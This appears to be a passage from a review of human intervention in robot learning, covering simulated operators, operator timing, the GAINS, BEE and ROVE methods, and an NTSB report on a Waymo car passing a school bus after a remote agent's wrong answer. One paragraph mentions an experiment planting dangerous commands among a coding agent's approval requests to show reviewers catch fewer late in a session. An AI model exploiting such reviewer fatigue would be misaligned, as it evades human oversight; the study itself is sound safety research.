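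### A simulated operator that waits for trouble

Testing a learning method with real people is slow, so researchers often use a program instead to decide when to intervene. Many of these programs react to a single bad action, including the one in the RLIF experiments. Teegavarapu and colleagues replaced that rule with one based on progress. Their simulated person intervenes with probability $\alpha$ when progress over the last $k$ steps is below a threshold $\delta$, and with probability $\beta$ otherwise. They fitted one set of values for all tasks and participants and used it to predict interventions in recordings they had not used for fitting.

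| Rule for predicting an intervention | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| At random, as often as people did | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| The robot's latest action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Progress is below the threshold | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Precision and recall measure how well a rule predicts when people intervened, not whether they were right to intervene. The progress rule is the best of the three, but more than four in five of the interventions it predicts did not happen. It flags about 29% of moments, while people intervened in roughly 8%.

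The fitted values also don't fully support the claim that people react to stalling. With a window of nine steps and a threshold of −0.158, a clear setback triggers the rule but a plateau does not. The simulated person has a 60% chance of stepping in after a setback and a 38% chance otherwise, so the timing of interventions depends only loosely on progress.

The model does better at comparing methods. The four-person trial of Q-OIL described earlier tested six learning methods in 48 runs. Simulations with the progress-based operator ranked the methods by final success rate in the same order as the trial. Random timing made HIL-SERL look better than it did with real people, and the rule about single bad actions favoured HG-DAgger.

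A random ordering of six methods would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching the human ranking. But HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn, so the order between them may mean little, and two of the other four methods were versions of Q-OIL. A larger doubt is that another four people might have produced a different ranking. The model is a reasonable way to choose which methods to test with people, but it can't replace those tests.

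### Slow, inconsistent and inattentive operators

An operator's timing matters most when there is little time to correct a failure. The operator in the mug example squeezed the trigger 1.1 seconds after the arm began to go wrong, which was quick compared with the Sirius operator's reaction time of about 2 seconds. Suppose reaction times average 2 seconds, with an invented standard deviation of 0.7 seconds. The operator will be in time in 92% of cases if help works for the first 3 seconds of a failure, but in only 24% if it works for the first 1.5 seconds. PHIL's preview of the robot's next movements can help because it lets the operator start reacting earlier.

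People don't always intervene at the same moment when they see the same failure again. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of failed robot attempts at 52 tasks. Each operator watched every video five times, each time marking when they would intervene. More than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 39% differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. These two knew what was coming after the first viewing, so operators seeing a failure for the first time may be less consistent.

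Inconsistent timing is a problem for methods such as RLIF, which penalises the action just before a takeover. At 20 actions per second, a shift of 3.3 seconds moves the penalty by about 66 actions, possibly onto a harmless one. Operators can also take over in response to a movement one day and let the agent succeed on its own after the same movement another day.

GAINS, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, deals with this by having its critic predict the whole range of possible returns, not just their average. Success earns 10 points, and the action before an intervention loses 1. Suppose one movement leads to 10 half the time and to −1 the other half, while another always leads to 4. The first has the higher average, 4.5, but GAINS chooses actions by averaging only the lower part of each range. If that part is the lowest 70% of outcomes, the first movement scores about 2.1 and the second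 still scores 4, so the robot takes the second, which is less likely to need an intervention.

In the simulated tests, a person decided when to intervene but a trained program made the corrections, so that poor steering would not obscure the effects of timing. GAINS reached 94% success at arranging boxes, the task where the older methods fell furthest behind. Zhang and colleagues report this as 44% above RLIF and 67% above HIL-SERL. After someone disturbed the scene, GAINS recovered in 80.3% of attempts on average. On two easier tasks, a method that copies the better recorded actions did about as well and learned faster. Two real robots, one picking up a spoon and the other inserting a USB plug, passed 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes.

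It is less clear whether GAINS succeeds because it handles inconsistent timing. Removing the cautious choice of actions lowered success on the box task by 13.4%, while removing a change to how the critic treats large errors, which mainly helps it learn from rare successes, lowered it by 30.7%. A direct test would make the operator's timing less consistent and check whether GAINS's lead grows.

Attention lapses are harder to measure, because a supervisor who misses one failure in a thousand runs leaves almost no evidence. Planting known failures solves this. Anthropic's experiment planted dangerous commands among a coding agent's approval requests, and testers caught far fewer of them late in a session. Someone holding the controls of a moving robot may do much better than someone clicking through requests.

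The drop has at least two possible causes, which call for different remedies. People may tire, in which case shorter shifts should help. Or they may come to trust an agent that has behaved well and check it less, as Zhu and colleagues suggest drivers do. A break between sessions should restore a tired operator's attention but gives an over-trusting operator no reason to check more, so planting failures before and after a break could help to distinguish the two causes.

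### Which parts of a correction are consistent

Only some aspects of an operator's movement may be reliable, while others are arbitrary. When someone guides a plug into a socket, the plug has to be at the right height, but the person's elbow can be almost anywhere. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, measured this on a two-armed robot that plugs in a phone charger. The spread of the operator's corrections varied about threefold across the seven joints of the corrected arm.

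BEE trains a small network to adjust the actions of a frozen vision-language-action model. A second network learns from past takeovers how a person would correct each proposed action, and how much such corrections vary in each dimension. In tests on interventions it had not seen, its predictions were closer to the person's action than the robot's original proposal was, for all seven joints. BEE then limits how far the policy may depart from the predicted correction:

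$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{(a_j - \hat a_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2} \le \varepsilon$$

Here $a_j$ is the policy's action in dimension $j$, $\hat a_j$ is the predicted correction, $\sigma_j$ is its predicted spread, and $D$ is the number of dimensions. If the predicted spread is 1 degree in one joint and 3 degrees in another, a 3-degree departure from the predicted correction adds 9 to the sum for the first joint and 1 for the second. Within the limit, the policy favors actions to which the critic assigns higher value, so it can improve on the operator where the operator's movements were arbitrary.

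Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with RLT, which also trains a small policy on top of a frozen model but does not distinguish between dimensions in this way. Both started with about 20 recorded episodes of corrections and had the same amount of further practice. Each success rate is based on 60 attempts.

| Task | Success before training | Success with RLT | Success with BEE | Steps under human control, RLT against BEE |
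|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 58.3% | 100.0% | 22.5% against 12.2% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 21.7% | 85.0% | 62.1% against 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.3% against 65.3% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% | 90.0% | 26.2% against 27.4% |

On the charger task, training with RLT made a good policy worse, although it reached 96.7% with about three times as much data. The charger and cloth figures cover only the final, precise part of each task. Applying one overall limit to all dimensions worked as well as BEE on the charger but far worse on the snack packet, so weighting by dimension seems to matter on the harder task.

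Consistent corrections can still be wrong. If an operator always lifts the mug 10 cm higher than necessary, the spread is small, and BEE will hold the policy close to that height. Tests with several operators would show whether the consistent dimensions reflect the task or one person's habits, but Zhao and colleagues leave these to later work. They also warn that the predicted spread is less reliable where corrections are rare, which probably includes the situations the agent has only just met.

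### When a rescue teaches the wrong thing

An intervention can rescue a robot without giving it a useful example to learn from. This is easy to see with humanoid robots. *ROVE* describes a system in which one person watches for trouble and pauses the robot. A second person, wearing a virtual-reality headset and a motion-capture suit, copies the robot's posture as closely as possible and then takes control of its whole body and both hands. Even skilled operators pull a hand back, hesitate or spend time getting used to the robot's position before making progress. The recording therefore includes behavior that comes from the handover and is not part of the task.

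The researchers trained one policy on such recordings with HG-DAgger, which treats every human action as a good example. On both test tasks, wiping a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster, this policy did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone, and it often hesitated as the operators had. Although the interventions were poor training examples, they did work as rescues, because the operators carried on until the task was complete.

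ROVE's own method learns from the same episodes but lets a critic decide which parts to favour. The critic is deliberately optimistic. With $\hat V$ for the return it observes or estimates some steps ahead, it minimises

$$\bigl|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{\hat V < V(s)\}\bigr|\,\bigl(\hat V - V(s)\bigr)^2$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the outcome is worse than the critic's estimate and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.5$ this gives the ordinary average. A higher $\tau$ gives more weight to good outcomes. For example, if half the recordings from a state lead to a return of −100 and half to −300, the average is −200, but with $\tau = 0.9$ the estimate is −120. A clumsy takeover then does little to lower the value of a state from which a good recovery is possible, and the clumsy actions themselves look worse than expected.

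The policy learns to favour the 30% of action chunks with the highest advantage, regardless of who performed them. In RECAP, the method of Amin and colleagues, the policy instead learns to favour every correction.

Over three rounds of practice and correction, success rose from 9 to 16 out of 20 test attempts (45.0% to 80.0%) on the whiteboard task and from 17 to 26 out of 30 (56.7% to 86.7%) on the toaster task. The robot's own attempts contributed to these gains, so the gains don't measure what the corrections alone added. More demonstrations also improved the policy, but robots trained with them rarely recovered from a failure, which suggests that practice and correction taught something the demonstrations had not.

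The position of the penalty for needing help may also matter. ROVE places it at the end of the adaptation stage, so the fumbling counts as part of the failure. Moving it to the start of the takeover, so that the fumbling counts as part of the recovery, lowered whiteboard success from 65% to 50%. Both versions used a longer lookahead than the standard one, which scored 80%. The drop from 65% to 50% is in the direction the reasoning predicts, but a difference of three successes in 20 could easily be chance.

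The cleanest test of a correction's training value would be to train two copies of a policy on equal amounts of data, replacing the corrections with other data for one copy, and then run both without help from the same starting positions. The answer also depends on the learning method, as the HG-DAgger result shows: the same recordings harmed a policy trained to copy them but were useful when training used a method that distinguishes good behavior from bad.

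### A wrong answer from remote staff

An intervention can also turn safe behaviour into unsafe behaviour. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, on the morning of January 12, 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside came towards a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

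A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove on and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody crashed. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the agent answered.

The NTSB report establishes this sequence but not its cause. The car was stopped, as the law required, until a human agent gave it a wrong answer. When the agency published the report in March 2026, it was still investigating all aspects of the case, including why the agent gave that answer. The report also does not establish what the car would have done with no answer, which is needed to judge how much harm the answer did.

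A count of interventions would record this case as one short request that staff handled. Nobody took over, and giving a yes-or-no answer takes almost no skill. But a wrong "No" puts children at risk, whereas a wrong "Yes" only makes the passengers wait briefly, so an operator could reasonably require a second person to confirm a "No". If each person were independently wrong 1% of the time, both would be wrong once in 10,000 cases. The real benefit would be smaller, because two people looking at the same unclear image will often make the same mistake.

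One measure of an intervention is whether the correction lasts. In December 2025, Waymo told the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that it was recalling 3,067 cars to fix a software defect that could make a car pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping for it. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had been adequate, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars.

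That timing is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the update had no effect, because the period after it is long and the fleet may have encountered more school buses. To measure the effect, investigators would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after the update. They would also have to separate violations in which the software made the car drive on from those in which a remote agent had told it to go.
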